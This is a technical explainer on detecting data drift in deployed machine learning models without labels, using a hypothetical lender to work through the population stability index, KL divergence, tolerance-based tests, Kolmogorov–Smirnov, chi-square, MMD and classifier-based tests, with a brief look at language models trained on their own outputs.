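# Detecting drift in deployed machine learning models without labels, and what carries over to language models that train on their own outputs

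## What a label-free monitor compares

Drift detection checks whether the data reaching a machine learning model in use still resemble the data its developers used to build and test it. Developers make such a model by fitting a function to past examples. A lender, for example, uses records of borrowers who repaid or defaulted to fit a function that estimates the probability that a new applicant will default. The true answer for each case, repaid or defaulted, is its label. With labels, monitoring is fairly easy because a team can count how often the model was right. Drift detection matters when labels come late or never, and the team has only the model's inputs and outputs. Lenders have worked this way for decades. Teams that train language models on the models' own outputs now face a version of this problem, but their models change along with the data.

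### Why the labels are missing

Labels for credit models arrive late because a default takes time to happen. FICO's *Research into Scoring More Consumers, Part 2* describes how the company builds its credit score from two copies of the same person's credit file, 24 months apart. The earlier copy supplies the predictive variables, and the later one shows whether the person became a good or bad payer. A lender that waits for such labels learns in October 2026 how well it scored the applicants of October 2024. US bank supervisors account for this delay in their guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) described back-testing, which compares forecasts with outcomes, at a frequency that matches the model's forecast horizon. Its replacement, the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), still treats comparison with real outcomes as a separate activity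 from ongoing monitoring for changes in clients, products or markets.

Hospitals also have to wait for outcomes, so they often use a substitute that is available sooner. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) gives the example of using readmission within 30 days in place of outcomes at 90 days. With this substitute, a patient who is readmitted on day 60 is wrongly counted as a success.

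Other labels disappear because someone acted on the prediction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a hospital model whose high-risk predictions trigger follow-up care. If the patient stays well, no one can tell from the record whether the prediction was wrong or the care worked. Similarly, a bank cannot observe whether an applicant it rejected would have defaulted on the loan, so later data cover only approved loans.

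Open-ended text may have no label at all. A summary or a reply to a customer has many acceptable versions, and judging one may take a human reader. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, and 15 of those sources reported the shortage of true labels as a challenge. Their summary is that labels "arrive late, never, or are removed by corrective action".

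A team can always log a model's inputs (income, employment and debts for a loan application, or a prompt for a language model) and its outputs (a class, a number or a passage of text). Many models also produce a confidence score, the probability that the model assigns to its answer. Teams working with text or images often store embeddings too, which are lists of numbers that represent the content so that similar items lie close together. None of these data show whether the output was right. Naveed and colleagues note that prediction drift, a change in the distribution of a model's outputs, can be observed without labels but does not by itself establish that the model has got worse. They also found that, of the 78 sources that presented a monitoring approach or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation and only nine reported one in live production.

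### Two samples and a test

A label-free monitor compares two batches of logged data, a reference sample that the team treats as normal and a recent batch called the current sample. The reference sample is often the training data or production data from a period when the model was known to work. Drift, or distribution shift, is a difference between the distributions the two samples came from.

The team also has to decide whether to compare each new batch with the same starting sample (a fixed reference) or with the batch just before it (a rolling reference). Suppose the share of applicants with irregular incomes rises by one percentage point a month from 20%. A rolling monthly comparison will only ever show a one-point difference, while a comparison with the fixed reference will show a twelve-point difference after a year.

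Two batches will differ a little even without drift, because different people applied. A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, here that both samples come from the same distribution, and raises an alarm only when the difference is larger than chance would usually produce. The false alarm rate, also called the Type I error rate, is how often the test raises an alarm when the null hypothesis is true. Power is how often it raises an alarm when the distributions differ, and it depends on how large the difference is.

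Suppose 20% of applicants in the reference data have irregular incomes, and the reference is large enough to treat that figure as exact. If 400 people apply each week and nothing has changed, the share with irregular incomes will fall between about 16.1% and 23.9% in 95% of weeks. An alarm that fires outside that band therefore has a false alarm rate of 5%. If the true share rises to 25%, the alarm will fire in about 69% of weeks, which is its power against that change. With 1,600 applicants a week, the band for the same false alarm rate narrows to roughly 18% to 22%, and power against the same change exceeds 99%.

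But with 40,000 applicants, a move from 20% to 21% sets off the alarm almost every time, whether or not the change matters to the bank. A week without an alarm is weak evidence that nothing changed if there were only 400 applicants.

### Three kinds of shift

Write x for the input and y for the true answer. The joint distribution P(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination of the two, splits into two factors:

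P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x)

P(x) describes who applies. P(y|x) describes how likely a given sort of applicant is to default. The same joint distribution also splits the other way, as P(y) P(x|y): how common default is overall, and what defaulters and repayers look like. *DC-Check* (2022), a checklist for building reliable machine learning systems, uses these factors to define the usual kinds of shift:

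- Covariate shift: P(x) changes and P(y|x) does not.
- Label shift: P(y) changes and P(x|y) does not.
- Concept drift: P(y|x) changes and P(x) does not.

A hypothetical lender illustrates how differently they behave. It records only whether each applicant's income is steady or irregular. In the reference period, 20% of applicants have irregular incomes. Of these, 10% default, compared with 2% of applicants with steady incomes.

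| | Applicants with irregular income | Default rate, steady income | Default rate, irregular income | Default rate overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 20% | 2% | 10% | 3.6% |
| Covariate shift | 40% | 2% | 10% | 5.2% |
| Label shift | 21.3% | 4.1% | 18.8% | 7.2% |
| Concept drift | 20% | 2% | 20% | 5.6% |

Covariate shift would occur if the lender started advertising to freelancers and the share of applicants with irregular incomes doubled to 40%. The overall default rate would rise, but a model that had predicted the right default probability for each group would still do so.

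Under label shift, the default rate changes, but defaulters and repayers each look the same as before. Suppose the default rate doubles from 3.6% to 7.2%, while 55.6% of defaulters and 18.7% of repayers still have irregular incomes. The share of all applicants with irregular incomes is then 0.072 × 0.556 + 0.928 × 0.187, or about 21%, which is barely higher than before. Yet the risk of default has roughly doubled among applicants with regular incomes and among those with irregular incomes, so the old model badly underestimates the risk for both groups.

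Label shift is a more plausible assumption in medicine. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) use the example of pneumonia. An epidemic makes the disease more common without changing its symptoms, so a cough becomes stronger evidence of it. They note earlier work that ties label shift to predicting causes from effects (a disease from its symptoms) and covariate shift to predicting effects from causes. Income is presumably a cause of repayment rather than an effect, so the label-shift assumption is somewhat implausible for a lender.

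As an example of concept drift, suppose a relief scheme that had kept irregular earners solvent ends. The same people apply, but the irregular earners among them now default twice as often. The inputs and the model are unchanged, so the predictions have the same distribution as before, even though accuracy may have fallen. Teams sometimes treat input drift as a warning of concept drift because the two often occur together, but *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (2024) points out that the presence or severity of one does not always match that of the other. Only two of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed monitor concept drift.

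The categories in the table can overlap. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, count any change in P(y|x) as concept drift, whether or not the inputs change, so the label-shift row is also concept drift under their definition. Their definition is more practical because real changes rarely leave the input distribution exactly the same. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that covariate shift and label shift can also overlap, and separates them by requiring P(x|y) to change under covariate shift.

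Real cases can be hard to classify as either covariate shift or concept drift. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives rising wages as an example of covariate shift, because a model that rates people by income slowly stops working as everyone earns more. But if a given salary no longer indicates the same ability to repay, then P(y|x) has changed, and the example looks more like concept drift. Credit scores may present a similar problem. FICO reports that the average US score has fallen two points since 2024, to 715, partly because student loan delinquencies are being reported again. A change in what credit records include can shift a model's inputs and also change what a given score means.

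Unlabelled data may not show which kind of shift has occurred. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. In the invented lender's logs, irregular earners rise from 20% to 21.3% of applicants. The default rate is now 7.2% if that is label shift, but 3.7% if it is covariate shift and the old risks still hold. The logged inputs are identical in both cases, so the estimate depends on which shift the team assumes.

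### KL divergence

A test gives an alarm or no alarm. It is also useful to have a number for how far apart two distributions are, and many drift measures build on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions P and Q over the same set of outcomes it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

The formula averages the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's two probabilities, weighting each outcome by its probability under P. The result is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

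Let P be the lender's applicants after the covariate shift (40% irregular, 60% steady) and Q the reference (20% and 80%). Then

KL(P‖Q) = 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.2) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.8) = 0.277 − 0.173 = 0.105

after rounding. One way to read the figure is as evidence per applicant. A batch of 100 applicants with exactly 40 irregular earners is e to the power 10.5, or about 35,000 times, more probable under P than under Q.

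Swapping the two distributions changes the divergence to 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6), which is 0.092. The divergence is infinite if an outcome has some probability under P but zero probability under Q, so a naive calculation fails if the current data contains even one new category.

KL divergence on the inputs measures only how much the input distribution has changed. It is about 0.0005 for the label shift in the table, where the model's probabilities are badly wrong, and nearly two hundred times larger for the covariate shift, which left the probabilities correct. It is zero for the concept drift.

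### The self-training loop

In a self-training loop, a model supplies its own training data. A language model generates outputs for a set of prompts, perhaps a dozen attempts at each. An automatic step then selects or scores them without outside verification, for instance by keeping the answer on which most attempts agree or by having the model grade its own work. The model trains on the selected outputs, and the updated model generates the next batch. One pass through generation, selection and training is a round. The team needs label-free monitoring because no proof checker or person confirms each answer, which would provide labels for measuring accuracy.

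In ordinary deployment, the model stays fixed while its inputs change. Lipton and colleagues rely on this in their example of a hypothetical pneumonia model that flags 0.1% of patients in the months after its training in August and 5% in January. Because the model is fixed, the change must come from the X-rays it receives. Models sometimes cause such changes themselves. Fybish and Susnjak describe a bank whose model rates an applicant as risky, which leads to a higher interest rate, which helps cause the default. They distinguish these model-caused shifts from external ones such as an ageing population. But until the bank retrains its model, the same application gets the same score every month. In a self-training loop, the model itself changes, so its outputs can change from one round to the next even when the prompts stay exactly the same. Since the purpose of the training is to change the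 outputs, nobody running the loop expects a null hypothesis of "no change" to be true.

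## The population stability index

Banks usually measure drift with the population stability index (PSI), a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. A lender sorts applicants into bins, such as income ranges, and compares the share of recent applicants in each bin with the share in the reference sample. It can do the same with the model's scores. A lender that watches only the average predicted default rate can miss drift, because two inputs can drift in directions that cancel out in the average, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures*. According to Yurdakul's *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (2018), a high PSI at a bank may lead to an internal investigation or an audit by the Federal Reserve.

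### The formula

Let p be the share of the reference sample that falls in a bin, and q the share of the current sample in the same bin. Then, summing over bins,

PSI = Σ (q − p) ln(q/p)

No term can be negative, because q − p and ln(q/p) always have the same sign. Multiplying out one term gives

(q − p) ln(q/p) = q ln(q/p) + p ln(p/q)

Summed over all the bins, the first part is KL(Q‖P) and the second is KL(P‖Q). PSI is therefore the sum of the two KL divergences, so swapping the two samples doesn't change it as long as the bins stay fixed.

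Suppose a lender has three income bins with reference shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the current shares are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first bin contributes −0.1 × ln(0.4/0.5), or 0.022. The middle bin contributes nothing. The last contributes 0.1 × ln(0.3/0.2), or 0.041, so PSI is about 0.063. The shares of the first and last bins both changed by ten percentage points, but the last bin contributes nearly twice as much because its relative change was larger.

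*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) argues that a single rare bin can dominate the index for this reason. Its example is an income bracket that goes from containing 0.1% of bad borrowers to 0.5%, and from 10% of good borrowers to 8%. The rise adds 0.006 to a PSI for bad borrowers. The fall is five times as large in percentage points but adds only 0.004 to a PSI for good borrowers. Rare bins therefore affect the index more than their size suggests, but 0.006 is far below the thresholds that banks use.

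Like KL divergence, PSI on the inputs measures only how far they have moved, not whether the model's predictions have got worse.

### How the bins change the answer

Equal-width bins each cover the same range of values, for example 10,000 dollars of income. Equal-frequency bins each hold the same share of the reference sample, so their edges are percentiles of that sample. Ten equal-frequency bins are common in credit scoring, as du Pisanie and Visagie (2020) note in *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards*. No equal-frequency bin starts out nearly empty, whereas equal-width bins at the extremes can hold very few cases.

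The PSI also depends on the number of bins. Suppose normally distributed scores all rise by half a standard deviation. The symmetric KL divergence without binning is 0.25. Two bins split at the reference median give a PSI of 0.155, four equal-frequency bins give 0.211, and ten give 0.238. Four bins with edges at the reference mean and one standard deviation above and below it give 0.218. A team with an alarm threshold of 0.2 would detect this shift with four bins but not with two.

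Coarse bins can also hide a change completely. In an example from du Pisanie and Visagie, ten bins that each held 10% of applicants later hold 5% and 15% alternately, which gives a PSI of 0.275. Merging neighbouring pairs gives five bins that each hold 20% both before and after the change, so the PSI falls to zero.

PSI also treats every variable as a set of unordered categories, an objection Tom (2022) raises in *Measures Of Population Stability and Instability*. If a tenth of applicants leave the middle income bin, PSI is the same whether they move to the next bin up or to the top one, as long as those two bins started with equal shares.

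An empty bin makes the PSI infinite or undefined, as it can for KL divergence. In simulations reported in *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator*, only four of 1,800 comparisons gave a finite PSI. Each compared 1,000 draws from a bell curve with 50, 100 or 1,000 draws from the same curve or a shifted one, using equal-width bins chosen by software.

Teams handle zeros in several ways, and the choice can change the result. Some replace the zero with a small constant. If a new category appears and takes 2% of the current sample, it adds 0.057 to PSI with a constant of 0.001, 0.105 with 0.0001 and 0.198 with 0.000001. With an alarm threshold of 0.1, either of the two smaller constants would trigger an alarm from this category alone. The unstable population indicator instead ties the constant to sample size, based on the idea of spreading one extra case across all the bins,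 so the adjustment shrinks as the sample grows.

Other definitions, such as the one in *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023), write PSI so that a bin with no current cases adds nothing. Oddly, a bin that falls from 10% to 1% then adds 0.207, but one that falls from 10% to zero adds nothing, although the resulting increases in other bins still count.

Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, recommends switching to the Jensen–Shannon divergence when some categories are small. The divergence compares each sample's distribution with the average of the two, so it stays finite when a bin is empty and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* notes that it is also less sensitive to real shifts.

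### Where 0.10 and 0.25 come from

Potgieter and colleagues trace the name of the index and its usual thresholds to E. M. Lewis's book *Introduction to Credit Scoring* (1994). In Lewis's example, a PSI below 0.10 needs no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a value above 0.25 may mean the model needs rebuilding. Lewis did not present these thresholds as a statistical test. Later credit-scoring textbooks repeated them. Some current guides use 0.2 as the upper threshold instead, including *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data quality measures for medical AI, and *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, from the documentation for the statistics package Minitab.

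Potgieter and colleagues call the Lewis thresholds arbitrary. Yurdakul objects that people use them without reference to the rates of false alarms and missed changes. The unstable population indicator paper advises against a single cut-off for all models, because a change that is important for one model may be trivial for another.

### What PSI looks like when nothing has changed

Chance differences between samples keep PSI above zero even without drift. Yurdakul and the statistician Joshua Naranjo worked out how far above, and Ba restates their result. Suppose there are B bins, N cases in the reference sample and M in the current one. With no drift and reasonably large samples,

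PSI / (1/N + 1/M) ≈ chi-square with B − 1 degrees of freedom

A chi-square distribution with k degrees of freedom describes the sum of k squared, independent, standard normal variables. It appears here because ln(q/p) is close to (q − p)/p when q is near p, so PSI is close to Σ (q − p)²/p, a sum of squared sampling errors. There are B − 1 degrees of freedom rather than B because the shares must add up to one. The average of a chi-square variable equals its degrees of freedom, which gives an average PSI without drift of about

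(B − 1)(1/N + 1/M)

With ten bins there are nine degrees of freedom, and a chi-square variable exceeds 16.919 5% of the time. If the reference sample is so large that 1/N is negligible, the 95% critical value for PSI is 16.919/M. The table compares this value with a fixed threshold of 0.2, using the chi-square approximation.

| Current sample | Average PSI without drift | 95% critical value | How often PSI exceeds 0.2 without drift |
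|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 35% |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.0009 | 0.0017 | practically never |

A lender that checks 50 applicants at a time against a threshold of 0.2 would get a false alarm in about one in three checks. With 10,000 applicants and ten equal bins, it would get no alarm until the change was as large as five bins each gaining about 4.3 percentage points and the other five each losing as much. The 95% critical value at that sample size corresponds to gains and losses of only 0.4 points.

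The chi-square approximation somewhat understates the false alarm rate in small samples. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million datasets for each setting, with equal bins and the rebuild threshold of 0.25. With ten bins, 50 cases and no drift, PSI crossed the threshold 23.6% of the time, compared with about 19% under the chi-square formula. The simulated rate fell to 0.9% with 100 cases and to zero with 200. Ba advises using the approximation only when every bin has an expected count of at least five, which requires at least 50 cases for ten equal bins. With fewer cases, a team can instead draw many samples of size M from the reference shares, calculate PSI for each and use the value that 5% of them exceed as the threshold.

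The critical value also depends on the size of the reference sample. If both samples have 100 cases, the critical value for ten bins is 0.338, twice the value for a very large reference. Ba calculates that with five bins and two samples of equal size, using the formula for a very large reference raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 31.5%.

In theory, PSI with fixed bins tends to decrease as either sample grows, because the part that comes from sampling error shrinks. Minitab's documentation instead states that PSI tends to increase with sample size, and gives this as a reason to consider adjusting the thresholds.

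Du Pisanie and Visagie tested the usual thresholds at sample sizes including the 10,000 to 100,000 cases common in the South African credit market. They simulated a million samples without drift at each of four sizes, from 1,000 to a million cases, and PSI never reached 0.10. But they also found that the calibrated critical values can be too sensitive in large samples. With 100,000 cases, a test at the 5% level rejected stability 99.99% of the time when one of ten bins fell from 10% to 9.5% and another rose to 10.5%. PSI for that change is 0.0005, and few lenders would rebuild a model over so small a shift.

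An exact test makes sense where the two distributions should be identical. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) uses the scaled PSI to check that an online experiment has assigned users evenly at random, where any real departure from even shares points to a fault in the assignment. The mix of loan applicants, however, changes a little all the time, so the hypothesis of no drift is almost certainly false.

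### Testing for more than a tolerated change

A test can check whether a change exceeds a stated tolerance, rather than whether there is any change at all. Du Pisanie and Visagie propose doing this with the largest relative change in any bin, |q − p|/p. For example, a lender might tolerate a 20% relative change, so a bin that held 10% of applicants could hold between 8% and 12%. The lender can also leave out the bins for applicants it would reject anyway.

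The test still has to allow for sampling error on top of the tolerance. Du Pisanie and Visagie simulated a population that had changed by as much as a 20% tolerance permits, with ten bins, six of which counted. For the test to reject at the 5% level, the largest observed change had to exceed 43% with 1,000 cases, 27% with 10,000 and 21% with a million. But small bins can easily show large relative changes, so a variable with many small bins will trigger more alarms.

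The Population Resemblance statistic (PRS), from Potgieter and colleagues, takes the same idea but combines the changes in all the bins:

PRS = Σ (q − p)²/p

This statistic is Pearson's chi-square divided by the sample size, and it is close to PSI when the change is small. The null hypothesis is that every bin's true share is within a tolerance δ of its reference share. The method treats the reference shares as exact.

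With some real change, M × PRS no longer follows an ordinary chi-square distribution. It approximately follows a non-central one, the distribution of a sum of squared normal variables whose means are not all zero. Its extra parameter, λ, measures how far the population has moved:

λ = M Σ (true current share − p)²/p

The true current shares are unknown, so the method uses the largest λ that the tolerance allows. With an even number of bins, λ is largest when half of them gain δ and the other half lose δ, which gives λ = Mδ² Σ 1/p. With an odd number, the largest bin keeps its share. Any smaller change within the tolerance then produces a false alarm rate below the stated one.

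For ten equal bins and 500 cases, Potgieter and colleagues use a tolerance of 0.94 percentage points. This gives a λ of about 4.4 and a 95% critical value of 0.049, compared with 0.034 with no tolerance.

This upper cut-off separates amber from red, where red means rebuilding the model. A lower cut-off separates green from amber. It is set so that a population at the worst case of a second, wider tolerance, for example 2δ, is rated green only 10% of the time. In the 500-case example, the lower cut-off is 0.031.

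Potgieter and colleagues tested these rates in simulations, drawing 100,000 samples at each of 30 sizes of shift, from none to several times δ. The designs included 50 cases in five bins and 10,000 cases in 20 bins. About 5% of results were red when the true shift was δ, as intended, and about 10% were green when it was 2δ. The method is therefore well calibrated, even with 50 cases, when half the bins gain and half lose the same amount, which is the pattern of shift the simulations used.

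Potgieter and colleagues also applied both measures to 20 snapshots of anonymised credit portfolios from a South African financial company. In the 14 snapshots with 500 or more cases, PSI with the Lewis thresholds rated 12 green, two amber and none red, while PRS rated three green, three amber and eight red. With 50 cases, PSI could give the more severe rating. One portfolio that should have had ten borrowers in each of five grades had 2, 9, 12, 13 and 14. Its PSI was 0.310, which is red under the Lewis thresholds, but PRS rated it amber.

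The methods disagree in these comparisons, but we can't tell which is right because the paper does not report whether the models in the red portfolios had started to predict badly. The comparison with calibrated PSI is also weaker evidence for PRS than it appears, because Potgieter and colleagues used critical values for PSI that assume a reference sample no larger than the current one, while PRS treats the reference as exact. In the 50-borrower portfolio, calibrated PSI gave green because the 10% critical value was 0.311. Treating the reference as exact for PSI too would halve that value to 0.156 and put the 1% critical value at 0.266, which would make the portfolio red.

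The recommended tolerance has a more basic problem. Potgieter and colleagues set δ as a multiple of the sampling error in a bin's share, because their approximation assumes shifts of about that size. The tolerance therefore shrinks as the sample grows. It is 4 percentage points for 50 cases in five bins and 0.15 points for 10,000 cases in 20 bins. One portfolio of 10,000 was rated red with a PSI of 0.0045. A bank that considers a one-point change harmless would presumably consider it harmless at any sample size, so this choice of δ defeats much of the purpose of a tolerance. The fixed 20% in du Pisanie and Visagie's example does not have this problem.

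A bank could choose δ by deciding how large a change in its overall default rate it could accept. If the default rate within each grade stays the same, a change of at most δ in each grade's share can move the overall default rate by at most δ times the sum of the grades' default rates. Suppose five grades have default rates of 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 16%, which add up to 31%. If δ is two percentage points, the overall default rate can change by at most 0.62 points.

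### The case for keeping PSI

PSI is easy to calculate and needs only the share of records in each bin, so a team can compare this month with a reference period without storing individual records. It also works for categories with no natural order, such as whether a customer applied online, by phone or in a branch. Du Pisanie and colleagues note that classical tests such as Kolmogorov–Smirnov, which depend on an ordering, are hard to apply to such categories. Because each bin has its own term in the sum, an analyst can also see which bins produced a high value.

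The better defence of fixed thresholds is that PSI can serve as an effect size, which measures how large a change is rather than how certain it is. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a moderate shift with a true PSI of 0.1. With ten bins, the chance of the estimated PSI crossing 0.25 fell from 55% with 50 cases to 0.03% with 500. Larger samples give more accurate estimates, so the estimate should stay below 0.25 when the true value is 0.1. They present the fall as a failure to detect drift in large samples, but someone who wants to act only on changes of 0.25 or more would be right to do nothing. The problem is the 55% alarm rate with 50 cases, since most of those alarms come from sampling error.

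Ba recommends reporting the estimated size of the change with a confidence interval, alongside the test result and each bin's contribution. This seems right and takes little extra work. A PSI of 0.18 with ten bins is strong evidence of drift if the current sample has 10,000 cases, but almost none if it has 50, because 0.18 is then the average PSI without drift.

A value of 0.18 is still hard to interpret in practice. Ba criticises the usual cut-offs for having no theory behind them, but offers rough bands for divergences in which anything above 0.20 is "large". Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest using the overlap between two distributions, which is easier for a manager to understand because it involves no logarithms. The overlap is the sum of the smaller of the two shares in each bin. In the three-bin example it is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2, or 90%, so a tenth of the applicants would have to change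 bins to make the samples match.

Neither number shows whether the change affects the model. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a scorecard that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as high risk. A new lender enters the market and runs a check on the whole population for its advertising, which adds one enquiry to everyone's file. PSI on that input rises and credit scores get worse, though nobody has become less likely to repay.

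## Two-sample tests on model inputs

PSI depends on where a team sets its bin boundaries, and it examines one variable at a time. Other two-sample tests don't use bins, and some compare whole records. Each test computes a single number, the test statistic, from the reference and current samples. This number tends to grow as the samples differ more. The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least that large if nothing has changed. A test at the 5% level raises an alarm when the p-value is 0.05 or less.

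### Tests for a single variable

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two samples of a numerical variable through their cumulative curves. A sample's cumulative curve F(z) gives the share of cases with a value of z or less. The statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two curves at any value of z:

Z = max |F_reference(z) − F_current(z)|

Suppose four reference applicants earn 20, 30, 40 and 50 thousand dollars, and four current applicants earn 35, 60, 70 and 80 thousand. All of the reference applicants but only a quarter of the current ones earn 50 thousand or less, so the curves are 0.75 apart at that point, which is their largest gap. Of the 70 ways to split eight people into two groups of four, 16 give a gap of 0.75 or more. The p-value is therefore 16/70, or about 0.23, which is too high for the test to flag drift.

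For larger samples of n and m cases, the 5% critical value is about 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m). This is 0.19 with 100 cases in each sample and 0.06 with 1,000. In the earlier PSI example, where normally distributed scores all rise by half a standard deviation, the true gap is 0.20.

For categories with no natural order, the equivalent is Pearson's chi-square test. It sets out the counts in a table with one row for each sample and one column for each category. The expected count E for a cell is its row total times its column total, divided by the grand total. With O for the observed count, the statistic is

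X² = Σ (O − E)²/E

Without drift, X² approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than there are categories. Suppose that of 200 reference applicants, 100 applied online, 60 by phone and 40 in a branch, and that the corresponding counts for 100 current applicants are 40, 30 and 30. X² is 4.29, below the 5% critical value of 5.99 for two degrees of freedom. If both samples are twice as large but the shares stay the same, X² doubles to 8.57 and the test detects drift at the 5% level. PSI is 0.063 in both cases.

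A team with many variables can run one test on each, but each additional test raises the chance of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing the 5% significance level by the number of tests.

Testing each variable separately also misses changes in how variables are related. Suppose half of a lender's reference applicants have high incomes and large debts, and the other half have low incomes and small debts. In the current sample, the high earners have small debts and the low earners have large ones. The distributions of income and debt are each unchanged, so neither test detects that the applicants are now very different.

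### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect such a change because it compares whole records. It relies on a kernel, a function that scores how similar two records are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²)

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two records. Identical records score 1, and the score falls towards zero as the distance grows. The width σ controls how quickly it falls.

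If nothing has changed, a reference record should on average be as similar to a current record as it is to another reference record. MMD measures departures from this. For n reference records x and m current records y, the unbiased estimate of its square is

MMD² = [1/n(n−1)] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/m(m−1)] Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2/nm] Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The first two sums run over pairs of different records, i ≠ j, because each record's similarity to itself is always 1 and would push the estimate up. The estimate is the average similarity within the reference sample, plus the average within the current sample, minus twice the average between the two samples.

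The name comes from an equivalent definition, in which MMD is the largest difference between a function's mean under one distribution and its mean under the other, across a family of functions determined by the kernel. *Data Fusion with Distributional Equivalence Test-then-pool* (2026) notes that the Gaussian kernel is "characteristic", meaning that the true MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so with enough data the test can in principle detect any kind of drift.

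A small example shows the steps. Three reference applicants earn 20, 30 and 40 thousand dollars, and three current applicants earn 50, 60 and 70 thousand. For the width, most teams start with the median rule, which *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) defines as the median of all pairwise distances among the observations. Six applicants form 15 pairs, and the median distance is 20. The kernel then gives these similarities:

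| Distance (thousand dollars) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.882 | 0.607 | 0.325 | 0.135 | 0.044 |

Within each sample, two pairs are 10 apart and one pair is 20 apart, so the average similarity is 0.79. Of the nine pairs that cross the samples, one is 10 apart, two are 20 apart, three are 30, two are 40 and one is 50. Their average similarity is 0.376. The estimate is 0.79 + 0.79 − 2 × 0.376, or 0.83.

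To judge whether 0.83 is large, the team uses a permutation test. It pools the six applicants, splits them into two new groups of three and recalculates the estimate. If nothing has changed, the original grouping is no more likely than any other. Putting 20, 40 and 60 in one group and 30, 50 and 70 in the other gives −0.31 (an unbiased estimate can be negative), and the average over all 20 possible groupings is exactly zero. Only the original grouping and its mirror image reach 0.83, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With three records per sample, the test can therefore never raise an alarm at the 5% level, even when the samples don't overlap. Four per sample is enough, because the smallest possible p-value is then 2/70.

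Real samples have too many groupings to try them all, so software draws B of them at random. *AutoML Two-Sample Test* (Kübler, Stimper and colleagues, 2022) gives the p-value as (T + 1)/(B + 1), where T is the number of these groupings whose statistic is at least as large as the original. Adding one to both counts keeps the false alarm rate at or below the chosen level for any sample size. This requires records to be interchangeable when nothing has changed. If each batch holds many applications from the same few households, shuffling the applications individually will make chance differences look too significant.

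The main practical drawback is the amount of computation. Two samples of 1,000 records form about two million pairs, and two samples of 10,000 form about 200 million. The software has to sum the similarities again for every shuffle. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) describes a variant that avoids shuffling and is hundreds of times faster, but has less power. *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2025) describes another variant that avoids shuffling.

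### Training a classifier to tell old data from new

A team can also detect drift by training a classifier to tell reference records from current ones. It labels reference records 0 and current records 1, trains the classifier on half of each sample, and measures the classifier's accuracy on the other half. If nothing has changed and the samples are equally large, no classifier can do better than chance, so the number of correct predictions follows a binomial distribution with probability 0.5. The labels depend only on when the data arrived, so the team can run the test without knowing who defaulted.

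With 100 held-out records from each sample, the classifier's accuracy must reach 56.5% (113 of 200) to raise an alarm at the 5% level. With ten from each, it must reach 75% (15 of 20).

Even the best possible classifier can have low accuracy when the drift is large. In the lender's covariate shift, the share of applicants with irregular incomes doubled from 20% to 40%. The best rule is to label applicants with irregular incomes as new and the rest as old. This is right for 40% of new applicants and 80% of old ones, so its accuracy is only 60%. An accuracy of 60% is usually enough to raise an alarm with 200 held-out records, but rarely with 20.

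Accuracy also discards information, since a record the classifier rates 51% likely to be new counts the same as one it rates 99% likely. Kübler and colleagues average the classifier's probabilities over each held-out sample and use the difference as the test statistic. For the permutation test, they shuffle these probabilities without retraining the classifier. They also prove that training with squared-error loss leads to the statistic with the highest power in large samples, so a team can use standard software.

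A classifier also helps a team see what has changed, because they can inspect the records it classifies as new with the highest confidence. However, training the classifier uses half the data, which leaves only the other half for the test.

### Why many dimensions weaken the tests

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 variables. Drift may affect only a few of them, or a few combinations, while the rest add noise to the distance between any two images.

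Suppose every record has d independent, standard normal variables, and the mean of one variable rises by half a standard deviation in the current sample. The average squared distance is 2d between two reference records and 2d + 0.25 between a reference record and a current one. Across pairs of reference records, the squared distance has a standard deviation of about 2.8 when d = 1 and 79 when d = 784. The shift therefore adds the same 0.25 in both cases, but the noise around it is 28 times as large with 784 variables.

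In *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) showed that the power of kernel tests falls polynomially as dimensions increase, in fair comparisons where extra dimensions do not make the difference easier to find. They attributed the belief that these tests cope well with high dimensions partly to confusing accurate estimation of MMD with testing whether it is zero. Even an estimate with a tiny error is useless for testing if the true MMD is smaller than that error.

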